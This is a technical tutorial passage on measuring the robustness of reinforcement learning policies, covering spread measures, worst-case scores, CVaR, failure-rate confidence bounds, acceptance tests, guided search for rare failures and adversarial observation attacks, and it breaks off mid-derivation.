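Neither the IQR nor the MAD reflects the failed run, and by either measure Policy A is least predictable at 0.20, where it falls every time. The IQR doesn't reflect failures until they make up about a quarter of the runs. Suppose 100 runs score either 10 or 88. Going from 24 failures to 26 raises the IQR from 0 to 78, but the standard deviation only from 33 to 34. The MAD is 0 until half the runs fail.

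Chan and colleagues use the IQR for all three of their dispersion measures:

- **Across time:** the IQR of the changes in performance from one evaluation to the next, within a sliding window of one training. Working with changes removes the upward trend, so steady improvement doesn't count as instability.
- **Across training runs:** the IQR of several trainings at the same point, after smoothing each learning curve.
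- **Across episodes of a fixed policy:** the IQR of the scores.

The measure across episodes corresponds to the spread in a sweep of a single frozen policy. The IQR cuts off the tails, which Chan and colleagues cover with separate risk measures such as CVaR. They avoid the standard deviation because scores during training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level. They prefer the IQR to the MAD because it better suits asymmetric distributions. These choices are reasonable as long as the IQR and the risk measure are reported together, because the IQR alone would show no problem with Policy A at a strength of 0.15.

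They also divide the dispersion after training by the median score, because policies with higher scores tend to vary more. For Policy A this gives 3/88, or 3%, at 0.15 and 4/10, or 40%, at 0.20. Dividing by the median keeps a policy from looking steady just because its scores are low, but, like other percentages, the result is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero.

Chan and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 30 times per task on simulated robots and ran every final policy for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but ranked relatively poorly on reliability afterwards. The tests added no perturbation, so they don't measure degradation, but they suggest that an algorithm that scores well may not score consistently.

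Steady training can also produce poor policies. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) used these metrics to compare reward schemes for agents that defend a simulated computer network, with 25 training runs per scheme. In the more realistic of its two simulators, the scheme that penalised only attacks on the main server gave by far the steadiest learning curves but the worst defenders, with an average of 2.77 compromised machines compared with 1.29 for the best scheme.

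### The case for reporting policy reproducibility

Flageat and colleagues argue that researchers should report a policy's reproducibility (the dispersion of its returns over many episodes) alongside its average return. They imagine two robots with the same expected return. One cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, while the other cooks a slightly plainer breakfast every day. Most people would want the second.

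The experiments covered four algorithms on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, learn from the reward at each step. The other two are evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered policies and move towards the ones with higher returns. The R-ES variant also rewards low variation. Each algorithm had 10 training seeds, and each final policy ran for 256 episodes. The noise affected the starting state, observations, actions, rewards or policy parameters. It was the same in training and testing, so the results show how policies perform under familiar noise, not under a distribution shift.

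| Robot and noise | Measure | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, actions | Average return | 6,752 | 5,003 | 4,349 | 4,790 |
| Ant, actions | MAD | 119 | 108 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ant, observations | Average return | −184 | 158 | 4,594 | 4,644 |
| Ant, observations | MAD | 56 | 144 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah, actions | Average return | 4,701 | 3,462 | 2,213 | 2,819 |
| HalfCheetah, actions | MAD | 210 | 139 | 182 | 134 |

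On the Ant, the evolution strategies were far more reproducible under every type of noise. With noisy observations they also had a higher average return, but with noisy actions their average return was lower, so a user has to choose between reproducibility and return. Flageat and colleagues suggest ranking policies by the mean minus a multiple of the spread.

In Flageat and colleagues' HalfCheetah results, plain evolution strategies had a higher MAD than TD3 under four of the five types of noise. R-ES had the lowest MAD, or tied for it, under all types except parameter noise. The paper concludes that evolution strategies are consistently more reproducible, but these results don't support that for the plain version.

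They chose the MAD because testers often run few episodes, so a few outliers can distort the estimate of the spread. This is less of a concern with 256 episodes, and the MAD discards a lot of information. If the breakfast robot burns the eggs on 15% of mornings and its other breakfasts are all equally good, the MAD and the IQR would both be 0. The standard deviation would be 36% of the difference in score between a good breakfast and a burnt one.

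The same thing seems to have happened in the Ant tests. The appendix of *Beyond Expected Return* repeats the ranking with standard deviations, and those figures give roughly 1,600 for SAC, 740 for TD3, 180 for ES and 60 for R-ES under action noise. The order is the same, but ES policies with a MAD below 1 evidently had a sizeable minority of episodes with very different returns. The MAD's resistance to outliers is useful if the outliers are measurement errors, such as a crashed simulator, but not if they are the robot's own failures.

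Tanaka and Mahmood instead use the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, divided by the full range of possible scores. For Policy A at 0.15 this is 63.8%, so it reflects the fall. It still misses failures that occur in fewer than one run in twenty, and with five runs it depends almost entirely on the lowest and highest scores. In their comparison of four algorithms, it ranked the algorithms in the same order as the standard deviation did. They had to exclude 27 of 48 tasks from that comparison because at least one algorithm scored so poorly that its small spread would have looked like an advantage.

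*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* favours tolerance intervals, which widen a percentile range to allow for a small sample. These intervals require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they need more data than most sweeps provide. To be 95% confident that the range from the lowest to the highest observed score covers at least 90% of future runs, a tester needs 46 runs. With five runs, the confidence is only 8%.

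### A flat mean curve with a wide spread

The spread between seeds can change how to interpret a degradation curve. In *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty*, Qi (2025) compared ordinary TD3 with GURAC, a version that discourages the policy from relying on unreliable value estimates. Qi trained each on a pendulum task with 10 seeds, then tested the final policies with increasing Gaussian noise on their actions. GURAC's mean score started higher and fell steadily, and its scores varied little between seeds. TD3's mean fell slightly less, so it would have the smaller average drop, but its scores varied enormously because training had failed on some seeds. Qi calls the apparent robustness of TD3's mean misleading.

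Qi suggests that TD3's policies may happen to resist this type of noise. The failed seeds alone could also have produced the flatter curve, since policies that score poorly without noise can't drop much further. In an invented example, seven of algorithm X's ten policies score 90 without noise and 70 with it, while the other three score 10 either way. All ten of algorithm Y's policies fall from 90 to 72.

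| | Mean without noise | Mean with noise | Drop | Spread without noise | Spread with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 66 | 52 | 14 | 38.6 | 29.0 |
| Algorithm Y | 90 | 72 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

X has the smaller average drop, although each of its working policies loses more than any of Y's. Its spread shrinks under noise because the scores of its working policies fall closer to those of the failed ones.

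The spread at strength zero is therefore needed for comparison. X's spread is already 38.6 without noise, so the noise can't have caused it. Policy A's spread rises from 0.7 to 34.7 as the noise increases. If the runs are training seeds, the tester should also list each policy's own drop and mark the policies that had failed before the sweep began. For X, the list would contain seven drops of 20 points and three of 0.

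## The worst score over runs

A sixth run at noise 0.15 could lower Policy A's worst score below 10 but could not raise it. With more runs, the mean and the spread settle around fixed values, while the worst score tends to keep falling. The worst score therefore depends on the number of runs as well as on the policy.

### More runs, lower minimum

If n runs are independent and have the same distribution, the worst score lies above x only when every single run does:

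P(worst score > x) = [P(X > x)]ⁿ

Each extra run multiplies the right-hand side by another number no greater than 1. For normally distributed scores with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, this gives the following averages.

| Runs | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected worst score | 68.4 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 54.9 |

If one team tests this policy with 5 runs and another with 100, their worst scores will differ by about 13 points on average. A policy with a mean of 85 and the same spread has an expected worst score of 59.9 over 100 runs, so it looks worse than this policy does over 5. The worst score is also less precise than the mean, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over 100 runs compared with 1.0.

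Even when policies are tested over the same number of runs, their ranking by worst score can depend on that number. Suppose a second policy is weaker on average than the first but steadier, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4. Its expected worst score is 65.3 over 5 runs, which is below the first policy's, and 61.8 over 30 runs, which is above the first policy's.

The same problem is better known for the maximum score. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much the scores of Atari agents vary, warns that choosing models by their highest score favours the most variable ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that much of the SUNRISE algorithm's published advantage over DER came from scoring it on each game by the best of eight settings. The minimum is biased in the opposite direction, so a team that tests its policy on more runs tends to get a lower score.

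If one study has n runs and another has only m, the larger study can calculate its expected worst score over m runs. Write x₍₁₎ for its lowest score, x₍₂₎ for the next lowest, and so on, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then

expected worst of m = Σ x₍ᵢ₎ × C(n − i, m − 1) / C(n, m)

where i runs from 1 to n − m + 1. For Policy A at 0.15, the result is 55.9 for two runs, 40.3 for three and 10 for all five.

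A version of this formula for success-or-failure scores is common in tests of language-model agents. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents that look up information, uses pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed. The estimate from c successes in n runs is C(c, k)/C(n, k). For 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the time. The formula is correct on average over many tests, but the estimate from a single test is very noisy when k is close to n. In this example, one more success would have raised it to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%. The formula works better when k is well below n.

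Taking the minimum over a whole sweep adds still more draws. If a perturbation had no effect, five runs at each of five strengths would be 25 runs under the same conditions, and the expected worst score in the example would fall from 68.4 to 60.3. When the perturbation does have an effect, the minimum usually comes from the strongest setting. Policy A's worst score is 88 if the sweep stops at 0.10, 10 if it stops at 0.15 and 5 if it stops at 0.20. A worst score is easier to interpret when it refers to a single strength and the report gives the number of runs at that strength.

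The worst score is still worth looking at. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) argue that an operator gets called out because of the worst case, not the mean. They tested eight language models on collecting trade records from a simulated service that sometimes fails. GPT-4o had the fifth-best mean but a worst score of 0.00, while the smaller Claude-Haiku-4.5 never scored below 0.787 out of 1. This shows that GPT-4o can fail completely on this task, but Claude-Haiku-4.5 could still score below 0.787 on an untested random seed.

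### How rare failures escape

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in the test is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate | Seen in 5 runs | Seen in 10 runs | Seen in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
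| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

The last column is the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, or ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) rounded up. A robot that falls in 1% of episodes and walks the track 50 times a day will fall every other day on average, yet a test of ten runs has a 90% chance of showing no falls. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that even 30 runs can be too few when scores are heavily skewed. For this robot, 30 runs would include a fall only 26% of the time.

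The same expression gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures. The tester looks for the failure rate at which n clean runs would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, and it is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 45% after 5 clean runs, 26% after 10, and 3% after 100. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, gives 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Ten clean runs can't rule out a 25% failure rate at 95% confidence, though they don't suggest that the rate is that high.

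Two-sided intervals are slightly wider. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up the training of robot policies, lists the 95% Wilson interval for every possible result of ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, which means a failure rate as high as 28%.

These calculations assume independent runs. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs without a break. Episodes that share a training seed can be correlated too. If one training run in 20 produces a policy that falls, a test of 1,000 episodes spread over five seeds has only a 23% chance of including such a policy, because it contains only five independent training runs. For very rare failures, random testing needs an enormous number of samples, as *Model-based Validation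 as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes, and a deliberate search for bad conditions is usually more practical.

### Low quantiles

A replacement for the minimum should estimate something that stays the same as the number of runs grows. One candidate is a low quantile, the score that a fraction α of runs fall below. The usual estimate is

q_α ≈ x₍ₘ₎, where m is αn rounded up

With 100 runs, the fifth-lowest score estimates the 5% quantile. In the normal example, the quantile's true value is 63.6 regardless of the number of runs. With 20 runs or fewer, the estimate is just the minimum.

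The formula for rare failures also gives the number of runs needed to bound a quantile with a given confidence. All n scores lie above the true α-quantile with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 5%, this probability drops below 5% at 59 runs, so the worst of 59 scores is a 95% lower confidence bound on the 5% quantile. The tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will score no lower than this. With 93 runs, the second-lowest score can serve as the bound instead, so the single most extreme run no longer sets it.

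This is a one-sided version of the tolerance interval. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) goes further and gives a lower bound on every quantile of a robot's scores at once, so a tester doesn't have to choose α in advance. The method also keeps the number of trials as small as possible.

A quantile doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are. For example, two policies that score 90 in 96% of runs both have a 5% quantile of 90, even if one scores 60 in the remaining 4% and the other scores 0.

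### The mean of the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does distinguish these policies, because it averages the scores in the tail:

CVaR_α ≈ [x₍₁₎ + x₍₂₎ + … + x₍ₘ₎] / m, where m = αn

At α = 5%, failed runs make up four fifths of the tail, so the CVaR is 66 for the first policy and 18 for the second.

The precision of a CVaR estimate depends mainly on m, the number of runs in the tail. In *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), the error bound for scores with a limited range shrinks as αn grows, so halving α roughly doubles the number of runs needed. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calculates a 10% CVaR from each batch of 20 episodes, so it is the mean of the worst two. It then averages the results over ten checkpoints and five training seeds, which reduces the noise but not the bias of the batch estimates.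 In the normal example, the worst two of 20 scores average 63.6, while the true 10% CVaR is 62.4.

This bias is small compared with the drift of the minimum, but it is still a reason to use the same number of episodes for every policy in a comparison, as Chan and colleagues advise. For another task, the same 2023 study used 500 episodes and a 2% CVaR, which puts ten episodes in the tail. Bates and colleagues ran 1,000 evaluation episodes for their network defenders with α = 5%, which puts 50 in the tail.

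Chan and colleagues also describe a test for whether two algorithms differ on a measure such as CVaR. They pool the runs, repeatedly divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and count how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the difference between the algorithms. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the divisions, the difference between the algorithms is significant at the 5% level.

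CVaR is more sensitive than a quantile to a few extreme scores. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives error bounds for quantiles that need no restriction on the tail, but its bounds for CVaR assume that extremely low scores are sufficiently rare. The walking robot's score can't go below 0, so the assumption holds here. On a task with unlimited penalties, one disastrous run could determine the CVaR estimate.

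### The probability of a score below a stated line

The third replacement asks how often the policy fails. The tester counts the k runs out of n that score below a fixed line, such as the 50-metre limit for an early fall. The estimated failure probability is k/n, and the Clopper–Pearson method puts an upper bound on the true value. The bound is the p that solves

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

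where δ is the permitted error, 0.05 for a 95% bound. The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound for clean runs above is a special case. In most spreadsheets, BETA.INV(1 − δ, k + 1, n − k) gives the answer directly.

For Policy A at 0.15, one fall in five runs gives a 95% upper bound of 66% on the failure rate. One fall in 100 runs would give 4.7%. Statisticians call the method exact because the bound holds at least as often as stated, whatever the sample size and true failure rate. However, the bound is often higher than necessary. *Physical AI* describes a tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, but two testers with identical data can then report different bounds.

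A failure probability depends only on whether each score is below the threshold. A robot that stops at 49 metres counts the same as one that falls at the start, and a general decline from 95 metres to 55 leaves the probability unchanged.

### CORE-RL's acceptance test

*CORE-RL* builds a full acceptance procedure on this bound for a buyer who can send observations to a supplier's policy and receive actions, but can't inspect the policy itself. An episode is a failure if the policy misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. Combining the two conditions prevents a policy from looking safe because it stops early. An Ant policy trained with PPO exceeded the safety budget in 97.5% of undisturbed episodes. With Gaussian sensor noise of 0.05, it never exceeded the budget, probably because it could no longer move fast enough to break the speed limit, but it failed the task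 in 86% of episodes.

The procedure's main noise tests apply noise of 0, 0.05 or 0.10 to the actions and to the sensors, which makes nine combinations. Each policy runs for 10,000 episodes in each combination. The buyer wants 90% confidence in all nine bounds together. Nine separate 90% bounds wouldn't provide that, because each has up to a 10% chance of being too low. *CORE-RL* therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% error by nine and so calculates each bound at 98.9% confidence. It accepts a policy in a given setting only if the upper bound on the failure rate is at most 5%, a limit that 449 failures in 10,000 episodes would meet and 451 would exceed.

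Ten of the twelve policies (four algorithms on three robots) failed this test without any noise. The other two came from TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts a penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. The table shows its failure rates with Gaussian noise.

| Noise | Ant | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81%, accepted | 4.60%, rejected | 2.87%, accepted |
| 0.05 on actions | 13.12%, rejected | 4.44%, accepted | 3.10%, accepted |
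| 0.10 on actions | 36.00%, rejected | 4.35%, accepted | 2.96%, accepted |
| 0.05 on sensors | 91.98%, rejected | 74.06%, rejected | 38.89%, rejected |
| 0.10 on sensors | 92.00%, rejected | 83.38%, rejected | 67.39%, rejected |

All three policies also failed in the four settings with both kinds of noise. The large differences are beyond doubt. Sensor noise ruins all three policies, while action noise harms only the Ant. (There was one training seed per algorithm and robot, so these results describe particular policies and not TRPO-Lagrangian in general.)

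The decisions for the Car are much less meaningful. The procedure rejected it without noise and accepted it with noisy actions, although nobody would expect noise to make it safer. The failure counts were 460 and 435, a difference of 25, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 29. Two further batches of undisturbed episodes gave failure rates of 4.59% and 4.81%. Pooling all 30,000 undisturbed episodes would give an upper bound of about 4.95%, and the Car would narrowly pass. A rejection close to the threshold therefore means only that the test couldn't establish a failure rate below 5%, not that it showed the rate to be above 5%. A report should print the failure rate and its bound next to the verdict.

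A failure rate can miss a drop in average reward. When the Car's actions arrived five time steps late, its policy had a failure rate of 4.20% and the procedure accepted it, but its mean reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6. The main text of *CORE-RL* calls this policy unreliable under delays, even though the detailed results show that the procedure accepted it in seven of the nine delayed settings.

The upper bound also depends on the safety budget. For the Ant under small adversarial disturbances, the average bound over nine settings was 3.2% with a budget of 100 and 37.6% with a budget of 50. Adversarial sensor disturbances of up to 0.06 led to failure in 3% of the Ant's episodes, compared with 92% for random Gaussian noise of 0.05. Either the two scales differ or the adversary was weak, so acceptance in this test is poor evidence about the true worst case.

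*CORE-RL* also gives a lower bound on the mean reward, but it is too loose to be useful. The point robot averaged 21.7 without noise, and its guaranteed mean was −278. The formula assumes only that the total reward lies within a known range, and for this task the range is so wide that 10,000 episodes are too few to produce a tight bound.

### How many episodes an acceptance test needs

Most testers can't run 10,000 episodes per setting, and testing a good policy takes fewer. *CORE-RL* lists the smallest numbers of episodes that establish a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence in a single setting.

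| Failures observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes needed | 45 | 77 | 105 | 184 | 538 | 2,275 |

With the correction for nine settings, a test with no failures takes 88 episodes per setting instead of 45. The required number of episodes grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the 5% threshold. Distinguishing an observed rate of 4.4% from 5% takes 2,275 episodes, 100 of them failures.

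*CORE-RL* suggests starting small and adding episodes only while acceptance still looks possible. This saves time, but a tester who checks the bound after each batch and stops at the first pass gives the policy several chances to pass. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%. A single check after 45 episodes accepts the policy 9.9% of the time, as intended. If the tester also checks after 77 and 105 episodes, using the limits in the table, the chance of accepting it rises to 17.6%. The tester should either fix the number of episodes in advance or divide the permitted error among the planned checks.

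### When to print the raw minimum

The raw minimum is still useful for finding a run to inspect. The report should include enough information for someone else to repeat that run. For Policy A, the entry could read "Worst score at noise 0.15: 10 points, lowest of 5 runs; training seed 3, episode 4, noise seed 1207."

If the simulator reproduces runs exactly, the tester can replay the episode with the same seeds and watch the fall. A second replay with the same starting posture but no noise helps to identify the cause. If the robot still falls, the noise probably didn't cause the fall. If it walks the whole track, the tester can compare the two recordings up to the point where they diverge. Sometimes a simulator error causes the fall, and then the score shouldn't count against the policy. The tester should correct the error and repeat the affected runs for every policy, because removing only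 the lowest score would make Policy A look better than it is.

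## Looking for failures that random runs miss

Suppose the walking robot falls only when it lands on a slippery patch just as its left knee motor weakens. A random test may never produce that combination, but a deliberate search might find it within a few dozen episodes. Researchers call the results of both kinds of test "worst-case" performance, although the term covers three different quantities.

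| Quantity | Takes the minimum over | Luck within an episode | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest random run | the episodes that happened to occur | included | rare failures |
| Lowest mean over a grid | a fixed list of conditions, with several episodes in each | averaged out | conditions between or outside the grid points |
| True worst case | every allowed perturbation | averaged out | nothing in the allowed set, but it is rarely possible to compute |

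If the grid lies inside the allowed set, its lowest true mean can't be below the true worst case. The lowest score from a random run can be above or below either value.

### The lowest mean on a grid

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a measure called ρ-robustness. They vary a robot's mass and friction and arrange the settings in a square grid, with the normal setting in the centre. The distance ρ of a cell is the larger of its two offsets from the centre, counted in grid steps, so a cell two steps heavier and one step more slippery is at distance 2. Then

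ρ-robustness = minimum, over all cells at distance ρ, of the mean return in that cell

For the Ant and Cartpole (the pole-balancing task), the grid had 11 × 11 cells, with mass and friction ranging from 0.2 to 1.8 times normal. The table compares ordinary PPO with one setting of PPO-PGDLC, the paper's variant of PPO that uses pessimistic estimates of the next state's value during training.

| Distance ρ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
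|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, PPO | 498 | 499 | 498 | 470 | 252 | 223 |
| Cartpole, PPO-PGDLC | 498 | 498 | 498 | 494 | 390 | 357 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,340 | 6,221 | 5,537 | 4,993 | 4,422 | 4,005 |
| Ant, PPO-PGDLC | 6,985 | 6,886 | 6,263 | 5,539 | 4,795 | 4,223 |

On Cartpole, the new method has the same baseline as PPO but scores much higher from distance 4 onwards. On the Ant, it scores higher than PPO at every distance because its baseline is better, but it loses more as the distance grows, so its lead shrinks from 645 points to 219.

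The measure covers only the cells at exactly distance ρ, so it can rise with distance. For example, another robust variant scored 5,554 on the normal Ant and at least 5,801 in every cell at distance 1. The lowest mean anywhere within distance ρ is the lowest of the measure's values at distances from 0 to ρ.

The choice of distance can also reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues tested policies for the Go2, a four-legged robot, on a simulated 7 × 7 grid with 25 episodes per cell. For a bounding gait, one version of their method scored 14.2, 13.6 and 11.6 at distances 0 to 2, ahead of PPO's 11.3, 11.2 and 10.5. At distance 3 it fell to 3.1, while PPO scored 9.0. They call this version the best for bounding, which is true only if performance at distance 3 doesn't matter.

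The lowest of several measured means also tends to be too low, because a cell is more likely to have the lowest mean if its episodes happened to score low. Suppose a perturbation has no effect and each cell's mean has a standard error of 2 points. The lowest of the 8 cells at distance 1 will be about 2.8 points too low on average, and the lowest of the 24 cells at distance 3 about 3.9 points too low. The curve would then appear to decline with distance. Running new episodes in the lowest cell and reporting their mean removes this bias from that cell's score.

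Zouitine and colleagues take the minimum over a whole grid instead of one ring. Their benchmark, RRLS, has six robot tasks, each with several sets of physical parameters. The hardest set for the Walker covers friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (normally 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (normally 3.93). The software divides each range evenly and tests every combination. In their comparison, they ran five episodes per combination for each of ten training seeds.

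A grid with ten values per parameter has 1,000 combinations for three parameters and a million for six, and a narrow region of failure can still lie between the grid points. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) describes a training algorithm that finds bad physical settings one at a time and uses them to guide the search for a robust policy. For a frozen policy, a tester could start from the lowest-scoring cell of a coarse grid, try nearby settings, and move towards lower scores.

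All these tests keep the physical parameters constant during an episode. An adversary that can change the friction at every step can also leave it constant, so it can do at least as much damage as the worst fixed setting. A good score on the grid therefore doesn't guarantee a good score when friction varies.

### Guided search for rare failures

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that had to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes. Such agents had reached human-level average performance. By optimising the maze structure to make the agents fail, the researchers found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, including some with very different architectures, also failed in these mazes, so a maze in which one policy fails is worth keeping to test later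 policies.

Random generation can leave such gaps because it rarely produces orderly layouts. Google Research's *PAIRED* (2021) shows an agent that trained on randomly placed obstacles and failed in a simple layout of four rooms because it had not learned to walk around walls. The random generator could have produced the four rooms but was unlikely to, so a random test with the same generator would hardly ever include them either.

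Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much time a guided search can save. One policy had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and another had to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall. The search could choose only the humanoid's starting posture or the shape of the track. It worked as follows:

1. During training, record each starting condition and whether the policy failed. Early versions of the policy fail often, so they provide many examples.
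2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
3. Draw a batch of starting conditions from their usual distribution, and run the finished policy only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the policy fails.

| Median over five policies | Driving | Humanoid |
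|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure by guided search | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, random testing took an expected 77 hours to find one failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a failure, which is more episodes than the policy's entire training used.

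Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. The policy selected using the guided method failed less than a third as often as the one selected using random testing.

The proportion of failures in a guided search is not the policy's failure rate, because the search deliberately picks difficult cases. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each case a weight:

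weight = (usual probability of the case) / (its probability in the search)

Suppose 1% of a robot's starting postures are awkward, and the robot falls from 10% of the awkward postures and none of the others. Its failure rate is 0.1%, and 1,000 random episodes have a 37% chance of containing no fall. If the tester starts half of the 1,000 episodes from awkward postures, about 50 will end in a fall. Awkward postures are now 50 times as common as usual, so each fall counts as 1/50 of a fall. The estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/50)/1,000, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

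With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. The method relies on weaker policies failing in similar ways to the finished one. If the finished policy has a new kind of failure to which the predictor gives a low probability, the search will rarely try it, and the estimate will usually be too low. They suggest running a random test in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This is sensible because a guided search that finds no failures doesn't provide the simple upper bound on the failure rate that the same number of random runs without failures would.

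### Adversaries with a budget

The true worst case also covers perturbations that change from step to step in response to what the robot does. Researchers often search for these with an adversary, a program that alters the policy's observations within a budget. On a game screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, a budget of 3/255 lets the adversary change each pixel by at most three levels in every frame, without changing the game itself.

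Finding the strongest adversary against a frozen policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary gains whatever the policy loses. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, point out that learning may not find the strongest adversary, and the policy then looks better than it should. Any adversary that stays within the budget gives only an upper bound:

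true worst case ≤ expected score against that adversary

The gap can be large. Liang and colleagues tested four policies on the Atari game BankHeist, three of them trained with methods designed to make them robust. They used three attacks, each with a budget of 3/255. One changes the policy's choice of action, one makes its preferred action less likely, and one learns from experience which changes reduce the total score.

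| Policy | No attack | Change the action | Make the preferred action less likely | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

A tester who used only the attack that changes the action would conclude that RADIAL-DQN loses almost nothing. The learned adversary cut its score by more than half with the same budget. The resulting score of 508 is only an upper bound on the worst score, because a better adversary might do more damage. A different attack did the most damage to the ordinary DQN policy, so it is better to run several attacks and report the lowest mean, confirmed on new episodes.

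One sign of a weak attack is a score that rises as the attack's budget grows. Every change within a budget of 1/255 is also possible with 3/255, so the true worst-case score can't be higher with the larger budget. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports slightly higher scores with larger budgets in some tests. Part of this may be chance, but the attack aimed only to change the action, and a different action can be a better one.

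### Lower bounds

A guarantee needs a lower bound on the score that holds for every allowed perturbation. For policies that choose from a short list of actions, Oikarinen and colleagues start by calculating a range for each of the network's outputs that covers every possible change to the input within the budget. Suppose the ranges are 4 to 7 for "left", 6 to 9 for "right" and 1 to 3 for "stop". The value for "right" is always higher than the value for "stop", so no allowed change can make the policy choose "stop". It might choose "left", because the ranges for "left" and "right" overlap.

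The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest total reward found by following every possible action at every step. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, this is a true lower bound. It may be too pessimistic, because the calculated ranges can include actions that no real perturbation would cause. It also usually takes too long to compute, because two possible actions at each of 80 steps give about 10²⁴ sequences.

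The greedy worst-case reward avoids this by following a single sequence. At each step, it takes the possible action with the lowest value according to the undisturbed network. Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with the absolute worst-case reward on short stretches of the Atari game Freeway. The two agreed in every episode at three of the five budgets, and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. In the remaining three episodes, the greedy result was too high. The greedy method can miss an action that looks harmless but leads to disaster later, so it approximates the absolute worst case but isn't guaranteed to find it.

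The greedy worst-case reward can still give a useful warning. An ordinary policy trained with the A3C algorithm scored 1,109 on BankHeist without an attack and 1,102.5 under an attack with a budget of 1/255, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0.5. Either the attack was weak, or the calculated ranges were much too wide, which is common for networks without robust training. The attack result alone is therefore poor evidence that the policy is robust.

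Liang and colleagues calculate the worst value of an action from its immediate reward and the worst values of the actions an adversary could cause next, so they don't need to follow sequences. The result is a lower bound if the calculation is exact and includes every possible action. In practice, they train a second network to estimate the worst value, and that network's errors can make the estimate too high.

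### A guarantee from small changes in probability

A simpler guarantee applies when a perturbation only slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next. Suppose an episode has H steps, each reward is between 0 and 1, and for every state and action the perturbation changes the distribution of the next state by at most e in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a motor that normally carries out every command now fails at random on at most one in a thousand, e is at most 0.001.

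The derivation compares the normal and the perturbed task side by side:

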